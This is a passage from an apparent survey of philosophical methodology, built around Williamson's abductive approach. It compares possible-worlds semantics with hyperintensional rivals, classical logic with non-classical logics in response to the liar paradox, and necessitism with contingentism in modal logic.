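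The new theory is more complicated than the old one and also weaker. According to the old theory, two sentences express the same proposition whenever both are true or both are false. This entails the new principle, because sentences that have the same truth value in every world also have the same truth value in the actual one. But the old theory allows only two propositions, one for all the truths and one for all the falsehoods, which is too few to explain "necessarily".

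Possible-worlds semantics proved very fruitful for philosophers. Around 1960, Kripke developed a version in which principles about necessity correspond to simple properties of the relation that holds when one world is possible from another. If every world is possible from itself, then whatever is necessary is true. If the relation is transitive (whenever a second world is possible from a first and a third from the second, the third is also possible from the first), then whatever is necessary is necessarily necessary.

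The same mathematics applies to knowledge. Ann can know something about her distant tree without knowing that she knows it, because the relation between worlds isn't transitive in this case. If the tree is 11 metres tall, then for all she knows it is 10, and if it is 10, then for all she knows it is 9. But if it is 11, she knows it isn't 9. One fact about relations explains something about both necessity and knowledge, so the theory passes the test for unification.

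It also fits well with probability theory, which starts from a set of possible outcomes and treats an event as a set of them. In an example from Williamson's *Contributions to Symposium on Overfitting and Heuristics in Philosophy*, someone looks at a tree and says, "This tree is dead." The sight of the tree can support the English sentence, despite their completely different formats, because each is compatible with some possibilities and not others. The sight makes the sentence probable if the tree is dead in most of the possibilities compatible with what the person sees, giving more weight to the likelier ones.

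Linguists took up possible worlds almost immediately, and computer scientists and economists soon afterwards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the possible-worlds framework "a success story of philosophy" but adds that it tends to miss finer distinctions.

### Finer distinctions and what they cost

"Two plus two is four" and "equilateral triangles are equiangular" are both true in every possible world, so in possible-worlds semantics they express the same proposition. Berto (2024), in *Hyperintensionality and overfitting*, objects that only one of them is about triangles. Theories that distinguish between contents that are true in exactly the same worlds are called hyperintensional. Philosophers have developed several kinds:

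- *Impossible worlds.* We add worlds where, for example, two plus two is five.
- *Truthmakers.* We ask not only whether a sentence is true at a world, but which facts would make it true.
- *Structured propositions.* A proposition has parts arranged like the words in a sentence.
- *Topics.* A proposition consists of a set of possible worlds and a subject matter, as Berto proposes.

Williamson thinks this change has much less to recommend it than the earlier one. Kripke and others offered a powerful new framework that transformed the subject within a decade. Hyperintensional theories started mainly from apparent counterexamples. After more than thirty years, they have had fewer uses outside metaphysics, and their supporters have not agreed on a framework. The organisers of an Oxford workshop in October 2026, "Does Hyperintensionality Earn Its Keep?", were more sympathetic, but PhilEvents' *Worldly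 Hyperintensionality and the Metaphysics of Explanation* quotes them as saying that there is no canonical hyperintensional framework and that even firm supporters of hyperintensionality would admit that their theories are more complicated.

Greco's woman who isn't sure whether 4 is prime shows what we can lose by making finer distinctions. Suppose someone offers her a bet that pays $6 if the die landed on 4. In the standard model with six possibilities, the bet is worth $1 to her at first, and nothing once she learns that the number is prime. In the model with twelve possibilities, its value depends on how we divide her confidence among them. If she gives all twelve an equal chance, each number still has a one in six chance after she learns that the number is prime, so the bet is still worth $1. If she is sure that the primes are 2, 3, 4 and 5, it is worth $1.50. In this model, we can't work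 out how learning that the number is prime affects her confidence in 4 unless we separately specify what she thinks about 4.

In a note to *Biting Bullets*, Greco says he thinks other attempts to model such people tend to face the same dilemma. If a model has enough structure to predict what people will learn and choose, it implicitly treats them as knowing a lot of logic. If it lacks that structure, it has no explanatory power.

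But people do make mistakes about logic, and a model in which nobody does is wrong about them. Berto calls the opposite of overfitting "underfitting", which means keeping a theory so simple that it ignores good data. He argues that our judgements about whether two sentences say the same thing may be good data, because they are stable across many kinds of sentence.

Williamson answers that some of these judgements come from a faulty heuristic. "The statement that grass is green is true because grass is green" sounds right, but it sounds wrong if we swap the two halves, although they are true in exactly the same worlds. This seems to show that "because" is sensitive to finer distinctions than that. But "furze is as prickly as gorse because furze is gorse" also sounds right, and "furze is as prickly as gorse because furze is furze" sounds wrong, although "furze" and "gorse" have the same meaning.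 Williamson suggests that we judge "A because B" by asking whether B would be a helpful answer to the question "Why A?", and "furze is furze" would not be.

Kit Fine, a philosopher at New York University, discusses this example in *Hyperintensionality* (Fine 2026), the text of a public debate with Williamson. He proposes to talk directly about the things in question, so that the choice of words doesn't matter. If we talk about the plant itself, the furze example no longer works, because we are only saying that a thing is itself. But if we talk about the proposition that it is raining, it still seems that this proposition is true because it is raining. This separates the two examples well, but it doesn't settle the dispute. The words "is true" still occur on only one side of the "because", so Williamson can still say that we are responding to the wording.

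### Fine's defence of truthmakers

Fine introduces truthmaker semantics with an example about a boy called Johnny. "Johnny is having ice cream" and "Johnny is having ice cream, or ice cream and chocolate" are true in the same worlds. On Fine's theory, a single fact makes the first sentence true, but either of two facts could make the second true. If the two sentences were equivalent, then when you told Johnny that he may have ice cream, he could argue that you had also allowed him to have ice cream and chocolate.

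Williamson objects that a common version of the theory has an extra degree of freedom, because it specifies separately what would make a sentence true and what would make it false. If a language teacher explained exactly what would make a sentence true, it would be unreasonable to complain that she had taught you only half of its meaning.

Fine (2026), in *Comments on Timothy Williamson's 'Overfitting and Heuristics in Philosophy'*, agrees that this is a real problem. His solution is a relation of exclusion between states. For example, a patch's being red excludes its being green, so its being red would make "this patch is green" false. What would make a simple sentence true then determines what would make it false. Fine denies that exclusion can be adjusted to fit the data. He thinks it is a constant, like the speed of light, and points out that his opponents also need a constant, because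 they have to assume a fixed collection of possible worlds.

Williamson replies that people can adjust a constant if they don't know its value. The number of dimensions of space is presumably fixed, but physicists who added another tiny, curled-up dimension whenever they got an awkward result would still be overfitting. He also argues that intensionalists can object to truthmaker semantics even if their own theory is a special case of it. If a theory of biology assigned every living thing a measurable life force, ordinary biology would be the special case where all the life forces are zero, but biologists could still object to the life forces.

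These are good replies, but the point about constants applies to both sides, since intensionalists could also change their minds about which worlds are possible whenever it suited them. Fine has shown that the difference in flexibility is smaller than Williamson suggested, but some difference remains, because Fine has to specify which states exclude which, whereas in possible-worlds semantics a sentence is false wherever it isn't true.

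Fine also argues that a more complicated logic can make other things simpler. "If Mary were at the party, then if Bill were there too, it would be a failure" seems equivalent to "If Mary and Bill were both at the party, it would be a failure." Fine wants a language that allows nested conditionals like the first but always lets us rewrite them as single conditionals like the second. He says that truthmaker semantics makes this possible and possible-worlds semantics doesn't. Williamson doubts that we should want it. Rewritten in Fine's way, "If this meeting hadn't been organised, then if it had been organised, it would have gone much as it did" becomes a sentence about a meeting that was both organised and not organised. Fine replies that he is designing a language for certain purposes, not describing English, and that it may be no great loss if the language can't express that thought. This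 is a real advantage, but only for people who share those purposes.

Structured propositions raise another problem. Logicians often define "it is necessary that p" as "it is not possible that not-p". If the two express the same proposition, and a proposition can be put together in only one way, then their outermost operations must be the same. The outermost operation is necessity in the first and negation in the second, so necessity would be negation, which is absurd. Fine avoids this by applying the rule that a proposition can be put together in only one way only to basic operations, those not built from other operations.

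Williamson asks how we can tell which operations are basic. We can define "or" using "and" and "not", but we can also define "and" using "or" and "not", so it seems arbitrary to choose one as basic. Fine is inclined to count both as basic. But then there must be a basic operation for "or" and a different, complex one that always gives the same results. Fine admits that the theory needs a lot of work and calls it "at the very worst, a promissory note".

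Very fine distinctions between propositions can even lead to a contradiction, the Russell–Myhill paradox. Suppose that for each set of propositions, there is a different proposition that all its members are true. Some of these propositions belong to the set they are about, and others don't. The set of all those that don't has its own such proposition, which belongs to the set exactly when it doesn't. Intensionalists can avoid the contradiction by saying that different sets sometimes yield the same proposition. Hyperintensionalists can avoid it only by adding restrictions.

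Fine and Williamson agree that applications would be the best evidence that a framework is worth having. Fine says that some linguists and AI developers now use truthmaker semantics, and that it connects two previously unrelated accounts of constructive proof. He also hopes to apply it to the theory of how evidence confirms hypotheses. Williamson answers that most work on confirmation uses probability theory, whose sets of outcomes have the same structure as Kripke's worlds. Kripke once told Williamson that the state spaces used in physics had partly inspired his own semantics.

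When Williamson asks whether hyperintensional theories are converging, Fine says that it is still early days. Williamson replies that if there were a unifying system to find, Fine would already have found it. This is a weak argument. The much faster spread of Kripke's framework supports his side better, because that comparison doesn't simply favor the older theory for having had more time.

### Lederman on belief reports

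Many people are confident that George Orwell wrote *1984* but doubt that Eric Blair did, because they don't know that "George Orwell" was Blair's pen name. On Williamson's view, these people are confident and doubtful about the same proposition because they think of it under different guises, such as different sentences. He doesn't make guises part of what a belief report means. He compares guises to the corrections scientists apply to a model's predictions when they know where the model goes wrong.

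At a symposium on Williamson's book, Harvey Lederman suspected that Williamson was keeping the theory of meaning simple by complicating the psychology, and then leaving the psychology out of the comparison. According to the *Contributions to Symposium on Overfitting and Heuristics in Philosophy*, Williamson agrees that this would be cheating, but answers that we need this psychology anyway to explain how people work out one another's mental states.

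Lederman and Jeremy Goodman prefer a theory on which the context determines which ways of thinking count, so that the same belief report can be true in one conversation and false in another. Williamson objects that this theory predicts readings that nobody hears. Suppose he says, "Someone thinks that I am a physicist." The most obvious way of thinking of this in the context is "I am a physicist", but only Williamson can think of himself in that way. So his sentence should have a reading on which it is true only if he himself thinks he is a physicist, but it doesn't seem to have one. Lederman also admits that his theory conflicts with some of our verdicts, since it implies that people are mistaken if they think "Lois doesn't know that Superman is Clark Kent" can be informative and true.

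Lederman's concern about hidden drawbacks is still partly justified. He suggests the simple rule that you believe something if you believe it under some guise. Williamson rejects it because the matching rule for confidence would make the same proposition both more than 90 per cent and less than 10 per cent probable for the same person. But Williamson offers no other rule, saying that belief reports are vague and that we have only the faintest idea of how they depend on the details of people's minds. His theory of meaning is simpler than Lederman's but weaker as an account of which belief reports are true.

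### Jago's middle way

The philosopher Mark Jago used to be a leading defender of impossible worlds. In *Impossible Worlds* (Jago 2013), he argued that they are worth having if they are theoretically useful in the right ways, for example in explaining how we can learn something from a deduction. By 2026 he was arguing that philosophers should take seriously a "medium-grained" theory, between possible-worlds semantics and theories that use impossible worlds.

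If any set of sentences counts as a world, then there is a world where "furze is prickly" is true and "gorse is prickly" isn't, and no two sentences ever have the same content. There are also worlds where "A and B" is true but A isn't, so someone could believe "A and B" without believing A. A medium-grained theory is attractive because it can exclude these worlds and still include some in which 4 is prime.

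The difficulty is deciding which rules of logic all the worlds in the model must obey. If they all obey a rule, then nobody in the model can fail to follow it. This does little harm with the rule that "A and B" implies A, which people rarely get wrong, but it does more with rules that people often break. Williamson can't reject a middle view, on which all the worlds obey some rules but not others, just because it adds something to his own view, since he accepts that overfitting comes in degrees. But he can fairly ask for a reason to require some rules and not others, apart from the examples that the theory was designed to fit.

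### When the virtues conflict

Fine says he hates complications as much as Williamson does, and that simplicity is a guide to truth. But when a simple theory conflicts with a convincing verdict, Fine is more inclined than Williamson to trust the verdict. Fine thinks philosophy isn't ready for big theories. Newton succeeded by ignoring complications, but nobody could have known in advance that this would work. In the early 1970s, Fine worked in Edinburgh with researchers who tried to discover the general principles behind recognising and producing speech. They failed, and computers now do these tasks with pattern-recognition techniques whose principles we don't understand.

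Neither philosopher has a scale for weighing one virtue against another. Kuhn thought that scientists don't either, and that two of them can accept the same criteria and still reasonably choose different theories. We can't solve the problem by counting how many virtues favour each theory. Suppose we rank three theories like this:

| Virtue | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplicity | A | B | C |
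| Strength | B | C | A |
| Fit | C | A | B |

A beats B on two of the three virtues, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two, so whichever theory we choose, another one beats it. In 2011 the philosopher Samir Okasha pointed out that the economist Kenneth Arrow's theorem about voting applies here. Suppose we want a rule that turns any rankings the virtues give of three or more theories into one consistent overall ranking. If all the virtues favour one theory over another, the rule should too, and its comparison of two theories should depend only on how the virtues rank those two. Arrow's theorem implies that the only rules that meet these conditions let the same virtue decide every time.

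We can avoid this result by considering how large the differences are and not only the rankings, as Akaike's criterion does. Philosophers can't be so exact, but they can often tell a large difference from a small one. It is usually worth accepting a conflict with one doubtful verdict to get a theory that unifies several subjects.

We can also make some choices without a common scale. If a theory is worse than a rival in some respect and better in none, we can drop it. We should then check that we have counted all the advantages and disadvantages, including complications in the psychology and simplifications in the logic. If one theory still ranks higher than its rivals on every weighting that informed people are willing to defend, we can choose it without agreeing on the weights.

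If the result depends on the weights, it helps to ask what we want the theory for. An economist predicting bets has good reason to use the model with six possibilities, while a psychologist studying mistakes about prime numbers needs a way to represent those mistakes. They can both be right about which model to use without settling which theory of belief is true. On present evidence, possible-worlds semantics has a clear lead in strength, unification and fruitfulness, while its rivals fit more of our judgements about subject matter and explanation. This makes it a reasonable default for work on evidence and knowledge, but gives less support to the claim that sentences true in the same worlds always mean the same thing.

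Williamson thinks it is good for philosophy that he and Fine are both so committed to their own theories. He takes this idea from Kuhn, who argued that scientists are often more attached to their theories than the evidence warrants, but that this attachment ensures someone explores each theory thoroughly. Students who have invested less in either side can then compare the results. But a philosopher doesn't have to be overconfident to do this work, since a philosopher can spend years developing a theory while thinking it is probably false.

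## Worked comparison: classical or non-classical logic

To compare two theories, we have to use logic to work out what follows from each. Most philosophers use classical logic, on which every statement is either true or false and none is both. A minority prefer a non-classical logic, usually because of a puzzle about truth, vagueness or quantum mechanics. Williamson thinks that we should choose between logics abductively, as we do between theories of knowledge, and that classical logic does much better than its rivals by this method.

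### Logical laws as claims about the world

Williamson (2022), in *Is Logic about Validity?*, argues that the most basic laws of logic are about the world. Textbooks usually introduce logic as the study of valid arguments, which makes it sound like a subject about language. Williamson adapts a definition that the logician Alfred Tarski gave in 1936. In the sentence "Either it is raining or it is not raining", the logical words are "either", "or" and "not". Replacing the rest with a variable gives "Either P or not P". The sentence about rain is a logical truth exactly when the generalisation "for every P, either P or not P" is true.

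The generalisation is the law of excluded middle, which means roughly that every state of affairs either obtains or doesn't. It doesn't mention sentences or arguments. We can generalise valid arguments in the same way. "If Napoleon is in Strasbourg, he is in France; he is in Strasbourg; so he is in France" becomes the law that, for every P and Q, if P and (if P then Q), then Q.

Graham Priest, who has argued with Williamson about logic for many years, still regards validity as the central notion of logic. But in *Reflections on Williamson on Logic and Validity*, Priest (2024) agrees that excluded middle is not just about language, because it rules out some substantial views. If it holds without exception, Aristotle was wrong to think that some statements about the future are not yet true or false. So was the mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer, who thought that mathematical objects are mental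 constructions, so that a mathematical statement is true only if it has a proof.

We therefore can't defend a law of logic just by calling it obvious. Even "everything is identical with itself" has opponents. A philosopher once told Williamson that most of his colleagues took it for granted that nothing is identical with itself. Williamson guesses they were thinking of how things change.

W. V. Quine thought that people who reject a law of classical logic are only changing the subject, because they have given "not" or "or" a new meaning. Williamson replies that a word's meaning depends partly on the community that uses it. Someone can have an unusual theory of negation and still mean what everyone else means by "not", so the disagreement is genuine.

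### The liar paradox

The best-known argument against classical logic starts from the seemingly trivial principle that "p" is true if and only if p. For example, "Snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white. Now let L be the sentence "L is not true".

1. By excluded middle, either L is true or L is not true.
2. Suppose L is true. By the truth principle, it follows that L is not true. So L is both true and not true.
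3. Suppose L is not true. Since L is the sentence "L is not true", it follows by the truth principle that L is true. So again L is both.
4. Either way, L is both true and not true.

In classical logic, anything follows from a contradiction, a principle logicians call explosion. Suppose L is both true and not true. Since L is true, either L is true or the moon is made of cheese. But L is not true, so the moon is made of cheese.

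People who keep classical logic must restrict the truth principle so that it doesn't apply to L. Everyone else can keep the principle, at least as permission to exchange p and "'p' is true", and weaken the logic. Beall (2019), in *On Williamson’s new Quinean argument against nonclassical logic*, describes the main ways of doing this. Suppose that a sentence could be true, false, both or neither:

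- "Not A" is true if A is false, and false if A is true.
- "A or B" is true if at least one of them is true, and false if both are false.
- "A and B" is true if both are true, and false if at least one is false.

In classical logic, every sentence is either true or false, and none is both. K3, which goes back to the American logician Stephen Kleene, allows gaps, which are sentences that are neither true nor false. Priest's "logic of paradox", LP, allows gluts, which are sentences that are both. FDE, short for "first-degree entailment", allows gaps and gluts. In each of these logics, an argument is valid if its conclusion is true whenever all its premises are true, even if some of the premises are also false.

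| Logic | Response to the liar | A familiar inference it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Classical | Restrict the truth principle | None |
| K3 | Reject step 1 | Ana came. So either Ana and Ben both came, or Ana came and Ben didn't. |
| LP | Accept step 4 but reject explosion | The keys are in the coat or the car. They aren't in the coat. So they're in the car. |
| FDE | Either of the last two | Both of these |

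The first inference fails in K3 if "Ben came" is neither true nor false, perhaps because Ben is standing in the doorway. Then "Ana and Ben both came" is neither, and so is "Ana came and Ben didn't", so the premise is true but the conclusion isn't. The inference about the keys would fail if "The keys are in the coat" were both true and false while "The keys are in the car" was only false. Priest doesn't think that sentences about keys are both true and false, but he thinks L is, and the argument about the moon has the same form as the argument about the keys.

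Rejecting excluded middle is not enough to escape the paradox. Intuitionists reject it, but they still infer the negation of any supposition that leads to a contradiction. Supposing that L is true leads to a contradiction, so they must conclude that L is not true, and the truth principle then implies that L is true. Defenders of K3 must therefore give up this rule as well. They also have trouble stating their own view, since they can't say that L is not true without asserting L.

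### Fit, simplicity and strength

Williamson (2017), in *Semantic Paradoxes and Abductive Methodology*, argues that the drawbacks of revising classical logic are much greater than its critics usually recognise. In a passage quoted in Hjortland's *What counts as evidence for a logical theory?* (2019), Williamson explains how to test a logic. We start from well-established principles of another subject, such as physics, work out what follows from them in each logic, and compare the resulting theories. A logic does badly if it takes us from good premises to a conclusion that the evidence contradicts.

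Classical logic does well on this test. Williamson says that it has been "tested far more severely than any other logic in the history of science". But K3, LP and FDE could not have done worse, because every argument valid in one of them is also classically valid, so they can never lead us from true premises to a falsehood that classical logic would have avoided. The track record shows that the extra inferences that classical logic allows have done no harm in science and mathematics and have produced many good results.

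The weaker logics fit our verdicts about truth better, since they let us keep the truth principle for every sentence. Williamson can answer that disquotation is a heuristic that already goes wrong in reports of what people like Pierre believe. That makes it easier to accept an exception for L, but we still have to say which other sentences are exceptions. The problem may also go beyond the truth principle. Stephanou (2020), in *Classical Logic and the Liar*, derives contradictions in classical logic from other semantic claims that seem even harder to reject. If the derivations work, classical logicians will have to restrict those claims too.

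Considered alone, classical logic is simpler than K3 or LP, because sentences need just two possible statuses. Beall considers FDE equally elegant, since it allows both gaps and gluts, whereas K3 allows only gaps and LP only gluts. But we should also count the complications that classical logicians add to their theory of truth. They have proposed many restrictions on the truth principle, and none is as simple as the principle itself.

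Classical logic's clearest advantage is its strength. Its laws about "and", "or" and "not" can't be strengthened without absurdity, because adding any general principle of this kind that isn't already a law makes every sentence provable. At the other extreme, FDE has no logical truths. It allows a stronger theory of truth, but for most purposes this doesn't make up for the weaker logic. Scientists in every field use "not" and "or", and few need a truth principle that covers sentences like L. Beall agrees with Williamson that many scientific theories can do without one. Quine advised philosophers to solve the paradoxes where they arise and not to "lay fairer fields to waste".

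Priest questions whether classical logic is stronger in any sense that matters. He says that whatever logic we choose will determine whether a given argument is valid. Williamson thinks this confuses a logic with a description of it. For example, we can completely describe in one sentence a logic in which nothing follows from a set of premises except the premises themselves, and that description settles which arguments are valid in it. But the logic has no laws, and a scientist who used it could never draw a new conclusion.

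Williamson makes a similar point about intuitionists, who can assert that excluded middle is not true in general. This claim doesn't follow from classical logic, so neither theory includes everything in the other. But the claim doesn't by itself make intuitionism as informative as classical logic, just as saying only that Einstein's theory of relativity goes wrong somewhere doesn't provide a theory as informative as Einstein's.

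Strength and simplicity alone can't decide the matter. Beall mentions the logician Robert Meyer's "pure system of irrelevance", which has a single axiom, p, and a rule that lets us replace p with any sentence. It is extremely simple, and no system could be stronger, because it proves everything. Williamson rejects such a system because it contradicts all our evidence. Beall thinks that classical logic may also be too strong, if there are true theories with gaps or gluts, which FDE leaves room for. Williamson warns that if we value a logic for leaving possibilities open, we have no natural place to stop before we reach an empty logic. But Beall doesn't claim that weaker is always better, and stops at the basic rules for "and", "or" and "not" that FDE shares with classical logic.

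### The mathematics that scientists use

Mathematicians would lose a lot if they could not use excluded middle. For example, it gives a short proof that an irrational number raised to an irrational power can be rational. If √2 raised to the power √2 is rational, it is such a case. If it is irrational, raising it to the power √2 gives 2, which is rational. The proof works without establishing whether √2 raised to the power √2 is rational.

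Critics of classical logic often reply that they can leave mathematics as it is. Hjortland suggested in 2017 that mathematicians may be relying on principles that hold for mathematics but not for every subject, in which case they could keep using excluded middle for numbers even if it fails for L.

Williamson (2018), in *Alternative Logics and Applied Mathematics*, doubts that we can keep classical logic for mathematics and use a non-classical logic elsewhere, because scientists apply mathematics to things outside it. Horvat and Toader (2023), in *An Alleged Tension between Non-classical Logics and Applied Classical Mathematics*, present his argument as a dilemma. Suppose someone thinks that mountains need a non-classical logic because it can be indeterminate whether this mountain is the same as that one. According to classical mathematics, for any *x* and *y*, either *x* = *y* or *x* ≠ *y*.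 If mathematics stays classical, they can't apply this theorem to mountains, and so can't count them in the ordinary way. If mathematics becomes non-classical too, someone has to rebuild it.

Williamson argues that the second course would make scientific explanations worse. Mathematicians use induction to prove that if some whole number has a property, there is a smallest whole number that has it. Applied to grains of sand, this implies that there is a smallest number of grains that make a heap, which many critics of classical logic deny. The American philosopher Hartry Field found a version of the principle that is safe in a weaker logic, but he had to assume it because he couldn't derive it from induction. Williamson concludes that scientific explanations would need extra assumptions wherever they used mathematics.

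One could say that scientists only pretend words like "mountain" are precise, and that the difference is too small to matter. Williamson answers that if the correct mathematics for vague things were non-classical, we would expect "vagueness errors" in scientists' predictions.

The argument is much stronger against non-classical logics of vagueness than against those designed for the liar. Almost everything scientists measure has vague boundaries, but they rarely apply mathematics to liar sentences like L. Suppose a page contains nine ordinary truths and L. A classical mathematician can say that the number of true sentences on the page is either nine or ten. A defender of K3 can't, which is awkward but doesn't affect physics.

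Horvat and Toader think the argument also fails for quantum logic. Quantum logicians deny that "A and either B or C" always implies "either A and B, or A and C". The exceptions are statements about quantities that can't be measured together, such as a particle's position and momentum. Physicists use classical mathematics to calculate the probabilities of measurement results, but any one experiment measures only quantities that can be measured together. Quantum logic agrees with classical logic about those quantities, so it never conflicts with the physicists' use of classical mathematics. This is a good answer, but it relies partly on reading the statements of quantum logic as being about test results. Quantum logic is harder to defend for someone who thinks it gives the most general laws of how things are.

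Tennant (2022), in *On the Adequacy of a Substructural Logic for Mathematics and Science*, denies that rebuilding mathematics in a non-classical logic has to be difficult. Tennant's Classical Core Logic omits two standard rules, one that lets us add irrelevant premises to a valid argument and one that lets us chain proofs together freely. Tennant says it still suffices for all of classical mathematics and for deriving the predictions that scientists test. If so, Williamson's objection doesn't apply to every non-classical logic, although it may still apply to those that give up excluded middle.

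### Beall's weak universal logic

Beall accepts that mathematics is classical, but thinks that logic is only what all true theories have in common. He takes this shared logic to be FDE, and each subject adds the further rules it needs. A chemist can ban gluts with what Beall calls a "shriek" rule, by which everything follows if something both is and isn't an acid. A "shrug" rule bans gaps by requiring that everything either is or isn't an acid. If a theory has both rules for all its predicates, chemists can reason in it exactly as they do now. Beall thinks that mathematical theories have always worked like this, which would explain why classical logic has been so successful in mathematics.

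Williamson had already objected that such additions are ad hoc, since "elegant explanations get as much as possible out of as little as possible". A classical logician derives every instance of excluded middle from one general law, whereas Beall has to add them subject by subject. Beall replies that nobody objects when physicists add assumptions specific to physics, such as that particles have spin.

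The comparison with spin isn't convincing. Physicists assume spin to explain particular facts about particles, and biologists have no use for it. But physicists, biologists and economists would all add the same two rules, which suggests a general law. Beall's view also has many degrees of freedom, because we can decide separately for each predicate whether to ban gaps and whether to ban gluts. A theory with ten predicates therefore involves twenty choices, and if it gives a bad result, we can always change some of them.

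Beall concedes that if every true theory turns out to need both rules, the classical account will be simpler and better, but doesn't think we can say this yet. Beall offers the liar as a natural example of a glut. So the disagreement is partly about how many exceptions there are. If the only good examples are sentences about their own truth, it seems simpler to put the exceptions in the theory of truth than to weaken the logic of every other subject.

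### Priest and Hjortland on the same method

Priest agrees with Williamson that we should choose a logic by abduction, and lists much the same virtues. But he thinks strength is only one of them, and that classical logic fits the data badly. For example, it allows us to infer anything from a contradiction, and "If A, then B" from "not A". He also points out that some non-classical logics have laws that classical logic lacks, so they aren't simply weaker.

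Like Beall, Priest thinks he can recover classical reasoning where it is needed. When a subject contains no contradictions, we can add explosion as a rule and reason classically. He even suggests that LP is in one sense the stronger logic, because its users can reason about everything that classical logicians can, and about inconsistent situations too.

Williamson (2024), in *Reflections on Priest's Reflections*, replies that by this standard we could strengthen any theory in physics by deleting one of its principles. We could put the principle back whenever we needed it, and in the meantime the theory would allow more possibilities. He also asks how Priest can tell which subjects are consistent. The only test Priest offers is whether the extra rule leads from truths to truths there, so the rule is ad hoc.

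Priest also can't simply treat mathematics as a consistent exception. He accepts Russell's contradiction about sets, and the language of set theory is part of the standard language of mathematics. If he added explosion for all sentences in that language, everything would follow. So, unlike a classical mathematician, he has to say which mathematical sentences explosion applies to. This is a serious objection to Priest, but not to Beall, who is willing to rule out contradictions throughout mathematics.

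They also disagree about history. Priest says that mathematicians could not have been following classical logic for thousands of years, since logicians formulated it little more than a century ago. Early users of the calculus even treated infinitely small quantities in contradictory ways. Williamson answers that mathematicians have long used proof by cases and similar rules without stating them, just as people use grammar. He thinks those who used the calculus hoped someone would eventually remove the contradictions, which is how scientists often treat problems they can't yet solve. Priest is right, though, that some respectable mathematics needs a weaker logic, since one modern theory of infinitely small quantities requires intuitionist logic. This shows that useful mathematics is possible without excluded middle, but not that we could rebuild most of mathematics without it.

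Hjortland accepts the method for the sake of argument and denies that the evidence favours classical logic. People's intuitions about arguments don't settle the issue, because they are least stable about the disputed rules. In experiments, people are also more likely to accept an argument if they already believe its conclusion. Hjortland grants that classical logic has been an unparalleled success in mathematics, but says this is unsurprising because logicians developed it to formalise mathematical proofs. It may still be the wrong logic for other subjects.

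In the 1960s, Hilary Putnam argued that if we reason classically about quantum mechanics, we have to accept that measurements disturb the quantities they are supposed to measure. He recommended quantum logic instead. Putnam later abandoned this view, but his argument used the same method as Williamson's, and it shows how evidence from physics could count against classical logic.

Hjortland is right that success in mathematics doesn't prove that classical logic holds everywhere. But it gives the classical logician a well-tested general theory. Critics have to show that this theory does fail elsewhere, not just that it might, or that a rival explains more.

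### Whether the comparison is circular

Comparing logics requires reasoning, and any reasoning follows some logic. If classical logicians use classical logic to show that their logic is best, their opponents may not be persuaded. It would be even worse if people who started with classical logic concluded that they should switch to K3, while people who started with K3 concluded that they should switch to classical logic.

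Williamson partly avoids this problem by requiring that the premises have good support that doesn't depend too much on which logic we choose. A laboratory measurement usually meets this requirement. Defenders of the rival logics can also agree on much of the reasoning, because every argument valid in FDE is also valid in K3, LP and classical logic. For example, they can all infer A from "A and B".

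Much of the remaining work is calculation. To check whether the inference about the keys is valid in LP, we go through a short list of cases. Nobody thinks the list contains gaps or gluts, so Beall and Priest can reason classically about it. Intuitionists can too, because they accept excluded middle for finite collections. Here the recovery of classical reasoning that Williamson criticises is useful to everyone. All parties can agree on what follows from what in each logic, and Priest accepts that LP has fewer valid inferences than classical logic.

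More ambitious results are harder to prove by methods that both classical and non-classical logicians accept. Logicians generally use classical set theory, parts of which intuitionists reject, to prove that adding the full truth principle to a weaker logic doesn't make every sentence provable. Critics who reject the methods of such a proof can still use it to persuade classical logicians, but they need a different proof to rely on the result themselves.

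The parties can also disagree about when evidence refutes a theory. Most people would give up a theory that implied A if they had excellent evidence for "not A". Hjortland notes that someone who believes in gluts (sentences that are both true and false) might have good evidence for both A and "not A" and accept both. Priest doesn't say this about thermometer readings, so the disagreement doesn't affect most scientific tests. But it matters a great deal for the liar paradox, which a classical logician takes to refute the unrestricted truth principle and Priest takes to reveal a true contradiction.

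## Worked comparison: whether there could have been different things

People who agree on the logic of "and", "or" and "not" can still disagree about the logic of "necessarily" and "possibly", which philosophers call modal logic. In *Modal Logic as Metaphysics* (2013), Williamson uses the abductive method to choose between two theories:

- *Necessitism* is the view that, necessarily, everything is necessarily something.
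- *Contingentism* is the view that necessitism is false. Most contingentists think that some things might not have been there at all, and that there could have been others instead.

"Everything" and "something" here cover absolutely everything, not just people or physical objects. The interview *On Necessary Individuals and Ways (sic!) for Them to Be* (Williamson and Gricius 2023) uses the First World War as an example. Contingentists think that if nobody had fought it, there would have been no such thing. Necessitists think it would still have been something, but only a possible war, not a war.

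Williamson also thinks there are things that could have been people but aren't. Wittgenstein, for example, had no children but could have had some. Sider (2016) explains in *On Williamson and Simplicity in Modal Logic* that, on Williamson's view, there is therefore something that could have been Wittgenstein's child. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Possibilism-Actualism Debate* discusses the children Pope Francis never had and explains why no ordinary object could have been his child. Nobody could have had different parents, and nothing non-human could have been human. So Wittgenstein's possible child must have no body, mass or location, and little is true of it except that it is identical with itself and could have been his child.

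### A short proof

This sounds incredible, but Sider shows that it takes only a few lines to derive necessitism from standard principles. He uses himself as the example:

1. Ted is identical to Ted.
2. So something is identical to Ted.
3. So, necessarily, something is identical to Ted.

Line 1 holds because everything is identical to itself. Line 2 follows by existential generalisation, the rule that whatever is true of Ted is true of something. We have used only logic, so line 2 is a theorem. Line 3 follows by necessitation, the rule that every theorem of logic is necessary. Since the argument uses nothing specific to Ted, we can generalise it to show that everything is necessarily something. This is also a theorem, so it is necessary too. In symbols, with □ for "necessarily", this is □∀*x*□∃*y* *y* = *x*, which is necessitism.

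### What contingentists have to change

Contingentists can block line 2 by adopting a free logic, which allows for names that don't name anything. In a free logic, we can infer "something is F" from "Ted is F" only if we add the premise that Ted is something. We can then prove only that if Ted is something, then something is identical to Ted, which contingentists can accept. But the inference now needs an extra premise every time we use it, so the logic has fewer theorems than classical logic.

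A contingentist who keeps line 1 as a necessary truth also has to say that Ted would have been identical to himself even if there had been no such thing as Ted. Williamson asks how anything could have properties if there were no such thing to have them. His "being constraint" is the principle that only something can have properties.

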